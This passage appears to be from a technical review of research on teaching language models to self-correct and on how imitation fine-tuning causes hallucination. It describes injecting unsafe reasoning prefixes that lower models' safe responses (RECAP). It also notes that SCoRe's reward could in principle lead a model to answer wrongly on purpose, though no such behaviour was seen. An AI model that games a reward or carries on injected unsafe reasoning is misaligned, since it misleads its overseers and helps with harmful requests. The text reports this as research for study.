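An earlier project, *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), did include RL, using two of Google's Gemini models. The model solves a problem, then receives an instruction to rewrite its solution because there might be an error. The instruction is the same whether or not the first answer was right.

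Without special training, a second attempt lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on 500 mathematics problems from 52.6% to 41.4%, because the model changed far more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Kumar and colleagues then tried two forms of supervised fine-tuning. In one, called STaR, they sampled pairs of attempts from the model, kept those in which a wrong answer became right, trained on them and repeated the process three times. In the other, they paired a wrong solution from the model with a correct one for training. They also tried adding examples in which both attempts were right.

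| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR, with right-to-right examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Paired solutions | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Paired solutions, with right-to-right examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
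| SCoRe, their RL method | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

(The last two columns give shares of all problems.)

Fine-tuning failed in two ways. First, the model learned to keep its first answer unchanged, a failure called collapse. When the training data included examples where both the first and second answers were right, the model trained on paired solutions corrected none of its wrong answers. Second, the mistakes in the training data differed from the model's own. As training on paired solutions went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of first attempts from the original model, but worse at correcting the attempts it now wrote itself.

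The clearest sign of this mismatch comes from programming. Training on paired solutions raised the share of another model's faulty programs that a Gemini model repaired from 47.3% to 59.8%, close to the 60.6% that SCoRe reached. But when the trained model reviewed its own programs, its success rate fell from 56.1% to 54.3%. Before that training, reviewing its own programs had raised its success rate from 53.7% to 56.7%.

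RL on the second attempt removed the mismatch, since the model now corrected its current mistakes, but training still collapsed. Both attempts improved, while the difference between them did not grow. On the training problems, a model earns the same full reward whether it answers wrongly and then fixes the answer or answers correctly at first and changes nothing, and the second strategy is easier to learn.

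SCoRe avoids the collapse by training in two stages. Write $y_1$ and $y_2$ for the two attempts and $r$ for the score, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the first stage, training maximises the average of

$$r(y_2) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\text{first attempt} \,\|\, \text{original model's first attempt}).$$

The penalty keeps the first attempt about as good as it was, so the model can only improve its reward by making better use of the second. The next stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for progress to the second:

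$$r(y_1) + r(y_2) + \alpha\,[\,r(y_2) - r(y_1)\,].$$

With $\alpha = 2$, two right answers earn 2 points, two wrong answers earn 0, and changing a right answer to a wrong one earns −1. Correcting a wrong answer earns 3, more than getting it right twice. In principle, the model could score higher by deliberately getting its first attempt wrong. The results show no sign of that, since first attempts were right 60.0% of the time with or without the bonus.

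Kumar and colleagues report that SCoRe improved self-correction in mathematics by 15.6 points. Before training, the model's accuracy fell by 11.2 points on the second attempt, whereas afterwards it rose by 4.4. Of the 15.6 points, 14.4 came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers, so the model mainly learned when to leave an answer alone. In programming, it did learn to correct more, raising the share of problems it corrected from 7.9% to 15.2%. Its accuracy there went from 52.4% to 64.6% on the second attempt.

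Ablation tests show that RL alone did not produce the gain. A model trained with RL on single answers scored 61.8% on its first attempt but only 59.4% on its second. Removing the first training stage cut the gain between attempts from 4.4 points to 2.2, as did replacing RL with STaR in the second stage.

Current models can still introduce new errors when they review their own answers. In *SIRIS* (2026), thirteen models judged whether errors in a simulation should overturn a research recommendation, and then reviewed their choices. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and introduced 10 new errors. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15, a net reduction of only two errors.

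### When an expert takes over midway

Software agents offer a version of the problem closer to DAgger. An agent may take up to 80 turns to fix a bug, reading files, running tests and editing code. If it looks in the wrong file early on, it ends up in a situation that a better agent's recordings don't cover. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, created training examples for such situations as follows:

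1. The student model starts work on a bug.
2. At a random turn between 0 and 30, a stronger model takes over. It receives the whole history, reformatted to look like its own, and nothing tells it that another model wrote the earlier turns.
3. The expert works until the task ends. The example is kept only if the final code passes all the tests.
4. The student trains by imitation on the expert's turns. Its own turns stay in the prefix but don't count towards the loss.

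In one case, the student spent 29 turns failing to find the bug, and the expert then found and fixed it. Plain DAgger would ask the expert for one action in each state, so there would be no complete attempt to run the tests on. *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer's plain account of the same work, compares the method with on-policy distillation, which needs the expert's probability for every token the student wrote. Companies that sell access to a model usually don't provide those probabilities. With expert corrections, the expert also writes out what to do after the mistake.

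The larger student had 32 billion parameters and had already trained on 2,000 recordings of its expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems.

| Further training of the 32-billion-parameter student | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 full expert recordings | 36.0% |
| 961 expert takeovers and 961 full recordings | 39.0% |
| 961 expert takeovers and 2,000 full recordings | 40.0% |
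| The same, without leaving the student's turns out of the loss | 31.8% |
| The same, without removing repetitive attempts | 36.4% |

After training on 961 expert takeovers and 961 full recordings, the student solved 23 more problems than after training on 2,000 full recordings. A student with 7 billion parameters improved from 13.3% to 17% on a related test. So expert takeovers help more than the same number of full recordings, although a mixture worked best.

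Training each student on its own successful attempts did little for the smaller one and seriously harmed the larger one. On some easy problems, a student read the same files over and over and still passed the tests, and training on those attempts reinforced the habit. Lauffer and colleagues therefore removed any attempt that repeated the same action three times in a row or ran at least 20 file-reading commands in a row. Fewer than one attempt in ten met these criteria, but when they were kept in the training data, the smaller student's score fell to 11%, below where it had started.

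It is less clear that the takeovers taught recovery. If they did, later takeovers should help more, because the student has had more time to go wrong. The scores were 31%, 32.4% and 32.6% for early, middle and late takeovers, a difference of eight problems between early and late. Lauffer and colleagues also had GPT-5 sort the failed attempts by cause. It labelled about 28 of the 500 attempts as ending stuck in a loop after training on 3,000 full recordings, and about 29 after training on the best mixture. The takeovers made the student better at fixing bugs but did not visibly improve its ability to get unstuck.

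Other developers build corrections into RL. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) describes a system that adds an error message to a model's failed attempts at using a tool and has the model try again from that point. It uses the newest failures first to keep the training close to on-policy.

### Errors and corrections in pretraining

The strongest evidence against the need for a model's own errors comes from models trained on planted errors at a much earlier stage. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained models from scratch on artificial school mathematics problems. Each problem describes linked quantities, such as the number of backpacks in each film studio, and the solution computes them one at a time in a workable order. The usual mistake is to start on a quantity before computing everything it depends on.

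At the start of each step, with a probability called the retry rate, a program inserted the name of a quantity that could not yet be computed, followed by a special token meaning "go back". The right step came next. Ye and colleagues trained the models on this text with the ordinary next-token loss and gave each the same number of tokens, so models with more errors in their data saw fewer problems.

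The training problems needed up to 15 operations, and the hardest test problems in that set needed 23. A model trained on flawless solutions got 78% of these hardest problems right. Training with a retry rate of 0.5 raised accuracy to 94%. Leaving the errors out of the loss was unnecessary. Even with a retry rate of 0.2, the model went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average, because a correct continuation was still more likely than an error at each step.

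These retries could account for the improvement. A model that made one error in about a fifth of the problems and usually corrected it would show a similar number. But the model can also learn from each planted error that a particular quantity is not ready, which could help it choose better the first time. The number of retries doesn't separate the two effects.

With slight adjustments, a model trained only on flawless solutions could predict with 99% accuracy whether a given quantity was ready to be computed, though it detected only about 60% of its own mistakes. Ye and colleagues used this signal to make the model go back and sample again whenever it detected an error. This raised accuracy only from 78% to about 80%, much less than training on corrections did.

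The timing of the training also mattered. Ye and colleagues took a model trained on flawless solutions and fine-tuned it on the text with errors using LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. Accuracy improved little or not at all, and the versions with the fewest added parameters lowered it to 63% on the hardest problems. Updating all the parameters worked, but it took as much text as the original pretraining.

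Even crude errors helped. In another version, the program inserted the name of a quantity from later in the same solution as a false start. Some of these were not errors, since the quantity could already have been computed. With a retry rate of 0.2, accuracy on the hardest problems was still 91%, almost the same as when every false start was a real error. At a rate of 0.5 it fell to 61%, perhaps because too many of the steps marked as mistakes were correct.

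The planted errors worked here, but the task made them unusually easy to use. The model makes essentially one kind of mistake, naming a quantity that isn't ready to be computed, and it can usually detect this once it has written the name. Going back takes a few words and leaves no wrong number to carry into later steps. In Wu and colleagues' multiplication task, by contrast, the model had to correctly redo the calculation it had just got wrong.

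Ordinary pretraining text may teach some correction as well. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), from Essential AI, reports that models begin early in pretraining to recover from errors planted in their reasoning, and that they improve steadily, long before any RL. OLMo-2-7B showed this ability on all six test tasks after 4 trillion tokens. These errors were planted too, so the result may overstate how well the models would handle their own.

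### Learning to backtrack from another model's reasoning

Many developers teach checking and backtracking by imitation. They take the long reasoning text of a model trained with RL, full of phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", and fine-tune a smaller model on it. The text is off-policy, so every error in it is the larger model's. The method can produce good results, and the Qwen team trained its student on larger models' answers to give it a starting point for RL and on-policy distillation.

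A student model trained on another model's corrections may not learn to correct itself. *First Try Matters* (2025) tested this using two kinds of solution that Qwen3-8B had written for 6,000 mathematics problems. In the first kind, it changed a wrong answer to the right one, and in the second, it reached the right answer and then only confirmed it. Two other models were trained on mixtures in which the share of corrections ranged from none to all. The corrections helped no more than the confirmations. In a related experiment, training on text with more reflection mainly made the first answer more accurate and had little effect on the ability to change a wrong one.

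This is evidence against the view that students learn to repair answers by copying repairs. But the measure counts only changes made after the student has reached a complete answer. If a student notices a slip in the third line and fixes it before answering, its first answer is counted as right, not as a repair. Some of the improvement in first answers could therefore come from self-correction before the answer was complete.

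Another test shows the limits of learning to correct errors by imitation. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on the reasoning of its larger R1 model. They gave the models 313 harmful requests and began the models' reasoning with 200 words of unsafe reasoning written by the smallest model in the group. The share of safe responses fell most for the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters, from 72% to 35%. The models had been trained on many examples of reasoning that changes course, but they often continued the flawed reasoning they were given. In mathematics, flawed openings also led to more wrong solutions.

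### Rewarding recovery from someone else's errors

Peng and colleagues then used flawed openings for training in a method called RECAP, which is ordinary RL with one change. For about half of the prompts with a safety element, the model has to continue from another model's reasoning, which leads towards helping with a harmful request or refusing a harmless one that sounds dangerous. The reward depends only on the final response, and the update leaves out the inserted text. The model can therefore earn the reward only by abandoning the opening, and it has to work out how to do that itself.

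The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter model responded safely to harmful requests. The flawed openings in the test came from a different model than those in training.

| Training | No inserted reasoning | After a flawed opening |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 45.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 73.5% | 57.5% |
| RL without flawed openings | 96.8% | 79.2% |
| RL with flawed openings (RECAP) | 99.7% | 98.7% |

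RL without inserted errors helped a good deal, even when a response opened with text unlike anything the model would now write. Adding errors from another model closed most of the remaining gap, without the mismatch that Wu and colleagues ran into. The model also became more helpful with harmless requests that sounded dangerous, so it was not refusing everything. In a further test, a Qwen model trained equally well on flawed openings from a Llama model, so the errors did not have to come from a related model.

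The openings did have to be wrong. When they already pointed towards a safe response, the model did worse than with no inserted text, because it could earn the reward by following the opening and had nothing to correct. The model also needed to practise starting its own reasoning. When every harmful request came with a flawed opening, it did not learn to start safely, and its scores dropped.

Safety may be a favourable case for this method. The model can tell from the request alone that the request is harmful, so it can ignore the flawed reasoning and judge afresh. It has no such shortcut when a long proof contains a wrong line. Peng and colleagues did not insert errors into their mathematics training, and they leave open which errors would be useful there.

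### What separates the successes from the failures

Training on a model's own errors is neither necessary nor sufficient for learning to correct errors. The pretraining experiment succeeded with errors from a simple program, and RECAP succeeded with another model's reasoning. STaR used the model's own errors, resampled in each round, but produced almost no self-correction.

| Method | Source of the errors | How the model learns the correction | Outcome |
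|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors in fine-tuning | A program | Imitation | Corrects planted errors, often misses model-made ones |
| STaR | The model itself | Imitation of its own successful repairs | Almost no gain from a second attempt |
| SCoRe | The model itself | Reward | Gains 4.4 points in mathematics, 12.2 in programming |
| Expert takeover | The student | Imitation of the expert | Solves more problems; recovery itself uncertain |
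| Planted errors in pretraining | A program | Imitation | 78% to 94% on the hardest problems |
| RECAP | Another model | Reward | 45% to 99% safe after a flawed opening |

Reward seems to matter most when a model could do well without correcting anything. In imitation, the few tokens of correction contribute little to the loss, and the model can reduce the rest by writing better first answers. A reward for the final result gives no credit for the phrase "I made a mistake" unless a better answer follows. But plain RL also failed to produce self-correction in Kumar and colleagues' experiment, because the model could earn the reward with a good first attempt. RECAP removes that option by giving the model a bad start, and SCoRe makes it less effective by keeping the first attempt largely unchanged and adding a reward for corrections.

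An error's realism matters less than whether the model can detect it. Wu and colleagues' planted errors looked almost exactly like real ones but helped little, while Ye and colleagues' false starts helped even though some of the steps weren't wrong. In the pretraining task and in RECAP, the problem statement contains the information needed to reject the error. If a model makes a mistake because it lacks some knowledge or skill, it needs a source of better answers at that point, such as an expert, a test it can run, or a reward that picks out its rare successes. The model's own rollouts show where those points are.

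Only Ye and colleagues have isolated the effect of the stage of training, and their results favour starting early or training for a long time. Wu and colleagues' fine-tuning was short by comparison, at 10,000 updates of four solutions each, and more of it might have worked better. Their models were also small, so their negative result may not hold for larger ones. But size alone is not a remedy, since among the DeepSeek models, a flawed opening hurt the largest model most.

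## Why can imitating better-informed answers teach a model to make things up?

A model that makes an arithmetic mistake can often correct it by redoing the step, but redoing a step won't supply a fact the model never learned. When the model doesn't know the fact, the best answer is "I don't know", but fine-tuning on answers from people who did know may teach it to state something anyway. Researchers call these confident false statements hallucinations.

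### One question the model can answer and one it can't

In a 2023 talk reported by The Decoder, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman explained the problem with two questions. The first is what genre *Star Wars* belongs to, and the reference answer is science fiction. The second is what the spin-off film about Han Solo is called, and the reference answer is *Solo*. Suppose the pretraining text covered the first fact but not the second. Fine-tuning on the first question teaches the model to give an answer it already has, but fine-tuning on the second teaches it to name a film when it has no information about which film is right.

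To see how the loss does this, suppose that the model finds 100 titles equally plausible and says "I don't know" with probability $q$. It then gives each title a probability of $(1-q)/100$. If we treat the answer as a single token, the loss is

$$-\log\frac{1-q}{100} = \log 100 - \log(1-q).$$

With $q = 0.9$ the loss is 6.9. The model can reduce it to 4.6 by never saying "I don't know", without learning anything about the film. Only memorising the title would remove the rest. Each unknown question in the training set requires the model to learn a different fact, but all of them lower $q$, so that change is the most likely to carry over to new questions.

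The opposite can happen when the model knows more than the person who wrote the answer:

| | The model knows the fact | The model doesn't know it |
|---|---|---|
| The reference gives the answer | Learns to say what it knows | Learns to assert without knowing |
| The reference says "I don't know" | Learns to withhold what it knows | Learns to admit ignorance |

A fixed dataset has one reference answer per question, but the best answer to train on depends on what the model knows. *Solo* is a good target only for a model that knows the film. If the people who wrote the answers said "I don't know" to 5% of the questions, a good imitator will say it about 5% of the time, even if it doesn't know the answer to 40% of the questions.

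This problem is separate from exposure bias, since it would remain even if every prefix were familiar. Having the model generate its own training text doesn't necessarily solve it. In on-policy distillation, a teacher that can supply the title gives "I don't know" a low probability, so the student may still learn to avoid that answer.

### Gao, Schulman and Goldberg

Others made this argument before Schulman. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) lists several earlier statements of it, including one by Leo Gao from 2021. Gao presented it as a calibration problem for behaviour cloning in general, in which the imitator copies the expert's confidence without having all the expert's information.

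Schulman applied the idea to language models by picturing a model's knowledge as a network of linked facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that reads answers from it. He predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers would hallucinate more, because they store fewer facts than the model they copy. In his view, a model can learn how to express uncertainty or question a premise through imitation, but it needs RL to learn when to do so.

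Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restates Schulman's argument and draws a stronger conclusion. For questions that call on a model's own knowledge, he writes that we "must use RL", because nobody knows what the model knows. He uses "RL" broadly, to include any method that scores the model's own answers. Like Schulman, he sees a role for imitation. He suggests using it first to teach the model to say "I don't know", because a model that never says this can't be rewarded for it.

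Readers of Goldberg's note objected that training all of a model's parameters might simply add the missing fact. They also objected that in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, models trained only by imitation hallucinated less than models that had also been through RL. Another reader replied that this was true only of the largest model, and by a small margin. The comparison is also a poor test of the argument, because the RL relied on people's preferences between answers, and Schulman warned that such feedback favours what sounds right.

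### When a guess becomes evidence

The argument so far concerns the first unsupported statement. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) analyse what happens when the model then conditions on its own guess as part of the prefix.

A small example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert who has been told where the prize is always opens the box with the prize. The recordings show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert had been told. A model trained on these recordings will correctly predict that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

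Now the model has to choose a box itself. Write $\theta$ for the location of the prize and $a$ for the box it opens. The model chooses according to its prediction of the expert,

$$P(a) = \sum_\theta P(a \mid \theta)\,P(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Sampling from this sum amounts to guessing what the expert was told and then acting as if the guess were true. After choosing a box, the model predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, because in every recording the opened box contained it. The real chance is one half, because the model's choice, unlike the expert's, is not evidence of where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues call this error a self-delusion.

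The remedy is to treat the model's own action as an intervention, written $do(a)$, which means that the model set its value without knowing $\theta$. The action then says nothing about the location, so

$$P(\theta \mid do(a)) = P(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The model can still learn from what it finds in the box.

A longer example shows how the delusion can outlast contrary evidence. A slot machine has five arms. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the imitator, which doesn't know which arm is best, pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. The loss cuts the odds that arm 3 is the best to a third of what they were. But if the imitator treats its own pull as an expert's, the pull multiplies those odds by six. Together, the two effects double the odds, so the imitator's confidence in arm 3 rises from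 20% to 33% after the loss, when it should fall to about 8%.

Ortega and colleagues simulated this game in runs of 20 rounds. In one run, the imitator pulled arm 3 in 19 rounds and won only five times. When it treated its own pulls as evidence, it was mostly pulling a wrong arm by the end of two of the three runs. When it treated them as interventions, it was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of all three runs.

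Something similar can happen in text. Suppose a model guesses that a painter was born in 1931. People who state a birth year usually know it, so the model continues as if the date were known and adds that she was 30 at her first exhibition in 1961. This is the faithful continuation described earlier, but here the prefix suggests a well-informed writer instead of a careless one.

Ortega and colleagues propose a procedure much like DAgger to train a model to treat its own actions as interventions. The model acts, and an expert who knows $\theta$ supplies the labels. DAgger's advantage over plain imitation shrinks as the model gets better at predicting the expert. But a better model or more data doesn't remove the delusion, because the recordings lack the hidden information.

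Recordings alone can't support this procedure. If the model opens box 2 where the recording has box 1, the rest of the recording no longer applies, and another recording that starts with box 2 may come from a game with the prize in a different place. This is a strong theoretical reason to let the model choose its own actions during training. However, the delusion this corrects is small when the prompt reveals most of what the expert knew, as when a model summarises a document included in the prompt. Even after this training, the model still opens its first box at random, but it no longer treats that choice as informed. Developers have to change the training target to make it say "I don't know".

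### Fine-tuning on facts the model didn't know

Gekhman and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning a model on new facts makes it hallucinate. They used Google's PaLM 2-S and short questions about people, places and works. To find out what the model already knew, they asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples, each time taking the model's most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. They counted a fact as unknown if none of these 170 answers was right, which was true for 36% of the questions. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

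The model was much slower to learn unknown facts than to learn to give answers it already knew. The unknown facts did almost no harm if training stopped when accuracy on separate validation questions peaked, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data. With longer training, the model memorised them and its accuracy fell. When half the facts were unknown, accuracy on new questions was 43.0% at the early stopping point and 38.8% after 50 passes.

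Training only on unknown facts did more damage. Accuracy on the facts the model had known best fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes. When the model trained only on its best-known facts, accuracy on them fell only from 98.7% to 98.4%. So Goldberg's reader was right that fine-tuning can add a missing fact, but adding facts this way made the model lose some it already had.

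The damage also spread to kinds of questions that weren't in the training data. Gekhman and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned to answer without grounds. However, they measured errors on questions the model could often answer correctly before this training, whereas Schulman's argument predicts guessing about things it never knew.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested that prediction more directly in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. A model that can't learn the individual answers to unfamiliar questions can still reduce its loss by learning what answers to such questions look like. Kang and colleagues call this a blind guess, and expected the model to fall back on it whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

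In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions with answers A to D. In one version of the training data, the right answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over the four letters. In the other, half were B and half were C. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over the four letters, and the second's approached half B and half C.

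Another experiment used trivia questions and three sets of training answers:

| Training answers | Behaviour on unfamiliar test questions |
|---|---|
| The true answer to every question | More wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, the true answer for the rest | More "I don't know" |
| The same number of "I don't know" answers, placed at random | No more "I don't know" than on familiar questions |

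The last row matters most. The model saw the phrase equally often in the last two sets, but it learned when to use the phrase only from the set where it appeared on things the model itself didn't know. This is good evidence for the mismatch argument, although it comes from only one model, now several generations old.

Kang and colleagues found the same problem in reward models, which score a model's answers during RL. GPT-3.5's answers contained many correct statements that a reward model trained on them could not check, and that reward model then scored unfamiliar statements too highly. A reward model trained on answers from Llama 2 7B, the model it was built on, avoided this. RL with the first reward model produced biographies in which 53% of the facts were true, compared with 64% for the second. On plot summaries, the figures were 54% and 80%.

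### Guessing or forgetting?

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 2024 experiment on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models and found the same pattern. Accuracy on known facts left out of the training data peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned new facts. Accuracy stayed stable when the training data contained only known facts.

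They offer a different explanation for the loss. In their main test, a model learned which country each invented place was in. Some places had realistic names, such as Bergadena, which combines parts of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model knew nothing about either kind, so if a habit of answering without knowledge caused the damage, both should have been harmful. With a million new facts, the model's accuracy on real places fell by 39 points when the names were realistic and by at most 4 when they were codes. Names that were part realistic and part code caused a loss between the two.

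Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with stored facts about similar things. After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, a model may start to place Milan there. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a related finding by Sun and colleagues that a model becomes more likely to produce newly learned answers even in unrelated contexts.

If interference is the cause, it may be preventable without on-policy training. Kaplan and colleagues kept the same fixed training text but penalized the model for moving away from an earlier copy's predictions on it. This cut the loss from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned almost as many new facts as it did without the penalty.

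These results weaken the 2024 experiment as evidence for Schulman's argument, but they don't refute it. Kaplan and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination only if the model got the question right before fine-tuning. They didn't measure whether the model guessed more often about things it had never known. Imitation could cause both problems, and Kang and colleagues' trivia experiment is evidence of guessing that interference doesn't explain.

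### A test on ordinary instructions

The experiments above mostly used short questions, but a typical answer in fine-tuning data contains many claims. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) broke answers from a public instruction dataset into single claims and tested whether the base model, Qwen 3 4B, could recall each one. Another model wrote five questions per claim, and the base model answered each question twice. A claim counted as known if at least two questions got an answer that supported it and at most two got an answer that contradicted it. About 79% of the factual claims counted as known.

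They then varied the share of known claims in the training answers while keeping the prompts fixed. Each version had 1,777 ordinary answers and 302 refusals. The table shows the results when the fine-tuned models wrote biographies of 500 people.

| Known share of the factual claims in training | Refusals | Claims that evidence supported | Supported claims in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | 2,679 |
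| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | 4,268 |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | 3,680 |

All three models trained on the same number of refusals, but only the first refused often. A possible explanation, based on Kang and colleagues' account, is that when the ordinary answers contain only known claims, refusal is the only response paired with missing knowledge. Unknown claims in those answers weaken that link, and including half of them reduced refusals nearly as much as including them all.

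The first model was more accurate partly because it wrote about fewer people, and it made far fewer correct statements in total. Its training answers also contained more claims on average (16.5, against 13.8 and 12.6). Becker and colleagues didn't control for this difference, and they ran the test on only one small model. Still, this test comes closest to the situation Schulman described, and the result matched his prediction.

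### Relabelling what the model doesn't know

The main reply to Goldberg is that developers can find out roughly what a model knows by asking it. They can then correct the training data and fine-tune as usual, without RL.

Kang and colleagues did this with their trivia questions, and Gekhman and colleagues tried it on the dataset in which half the facts were unknown. After they replaced the unknown answers with "I don't know", the model answered 58.7% of new questions at the early stopping point and got 61.8% of those right. Wrong answers therefore fell from 57% of all questions to about 22%. Correct answers also fell, from 43% to about 36%, so the relabelled data taught the model to withhold some correct answers it could have given. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was still 61.8% after 50 passes through the data, whereas memorising the original answers had been harmful.

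Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, keep the right answer in the training text and add a statement about the model's confidence:

1. Ask the model every training question and compare its answer with the reference.
2. Add "I am sure" after the reference answer if the model was right, and "I am unsure" if it was wrong.
3. Fine-tune on the result with the ordinary next-token loss.

They scored the models by average precision, which is high when right answers get more confidence than wrong ones. For the largest model they tested, LLaMA-13B, R-Tuning raised the score on a multiple-choice test from 51.9 to 68.9. Smaller models gained less, and ordinary fine-tuning sometimes scored higher. For example, on factual questions from new subject areas, LLaMA-7B scored 74.6 with R-Tuning and 78.1 with ordinary fine-tuning. A variant of R-Tuning sorts the questions without reference answers.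 It asks the model each question ten times and marks the half with the least consistent answers as unsure.

A long answer may contain some claims the model knows and others it doesn't, so Becker and colleagues had another model rewrite each answer without the unknown claims, or replace it with a refusal if too little remained. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen 3 4B, this raised the share of supported claims in biographies from 36.0% to 56.2%, but refusals rose from 4 to 252 out of 500. The model trained this way also refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, mostly requests for creative writing.

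These methods need the model's own samples, but not on-policy updates. They use the samples to find where its knowledge ends, then take the training text from the reference answer or a fixed phrase. FLAME, an older method that Becker and colleagues also tested, instead replaces the reference answers to factual questions with the base model's own unchecked answers. This gave no improvement, with 34.0% of the claims in biographies supported. A model's own answers can also contain guesses, and training on them unchecked teaches it to keep guessing. In these experiments, checking what the model knew mattered more than having it write the training text.

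The labels describe the model as it was when developers tested it. A different base model needs its own set, and Becker and colleagues made one for each of the two they used. Labels can also go out of date as a model changes. If later training teaches the model a fact it once lacked, an old "I don't know" label teaches it to withhold the answer. An old "I am sure" label encourages a confident mistake if the model has since forgotten the fact. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, ordinary fine-tuning on a dataset half made up of facts the model didn't know taught it about 95% of those facts, but afterward it could answer only 78% of the questions it had known that were kept out of training.

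Short fine-tuning on relabelled data probably changes the model less, since the model no longer has to learn the missing facts. Developers could repeat the test between rounds of longer training, but Gekhman and colleagues' version took more than 15 million model runs to sort their dataset once. The more often developers repeat the test, the closer the procedure comes to RL with a checkable answer.

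## Does training on its own answers teach a model to say it does not know?

RL avoids the problem of outdated labels because each update depends on how well the model currently answers. It can train the model to say "I don't know" to questions it gets wrong and to answer those it gets right, as long as a wrong answer scores worse than no answer.

### When does it pay to answer?

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs $c$ points and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns on average

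$$p - c(1-p), \qquad \text{which is positive only if} \qquad p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

With $c = 1$ the model should answer only if its chance of being right is above 50%, and with $c = 9$ only if it is above 90%. With $c = 0$ the threshold is zero, so even a guess with one chance in a thousand of being right is worth making. More generally, if a right answer earns $r$, abstaining earns $a$ and a wrong answer earns $w$, the threshold is $(a-w)/(r-w)$.

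A model can learn this rule through the update described earlier, which compares each answer with the average of its group. Suppose a model gives three wrong answers and one "I don't know" to a question about an obscure painter. With $c = 1$, the average score is −0.75, so "I don't know" has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.25. With $c = 0$, all four answers score zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. Now suppose the model gives three right answers and one "I don't know" to an easier question. The average score is 0.75 for any $c$, so "I don't know" has an advantage of −0.75.

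With $c = 0$, "I don't know" can never have a positive advantage, because no answer scores lower. Every update that directly affects the phrase makes it less likely. The model writes all its own training text in both cases, so on-policy sampling is not enough to teach abstention, and whether the model learns to abstain or to guess depends on the reward.

The model also needs some internal sign of which questions it is likely to get wrong. Without one, its best strategy would be to answer every question or none, depending on its average accuracy.

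### Why models guess in the first place

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that pretraining produces false statements even if the training text contains none. They compare writing with a sorting task, in which half of the statements come from the training distribution, the other half are random errors, and the model has to tell them apart. Any language model can do this by checking whether it gives a statement more than a certain probability. A model that rarely wrote errors would also sort well, so poor sorting implies errors in writing:

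$$\text{error rate in writing} \;\gtrsim\; 2 \times \text{error rate in sorting}.$$

The exact bound subtracts two terms. One is the ratio of valid to erroneous statements, which is small for a birthday because one date is right and 364 are wrong. The other is miscalibration, the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the cut-off and their true share. Pretraining tends to make this difference small, because otherwise simply rescaling those probabilities would reduce the loss.

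Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that is missing from its training text. The share of birthday facts that appear exactly once in the text gives an estimate of how much is missing, much as a naturalist who has seen many species only once should expect to have missed others. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

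Kalai and colleagues trace the errors to fitting the distribution of text. Their argument doesn't depend on teacher forcing or on predicting one token at a time, so closing the gap between training and use would not remove the errors. A finished system can still avoid them. For example, a program that answers from a fixed list and otherwise says "I don't know" makes no errors, though it is a poor model of how people write. The theory also depends on what counts as an error. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version, by Kalai and Vempala, doesn't define truth beyond the training documents, so a model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating whenever it produces a statement that is not in Wikipedia. The 2025 version separates valid statements from errors directly.

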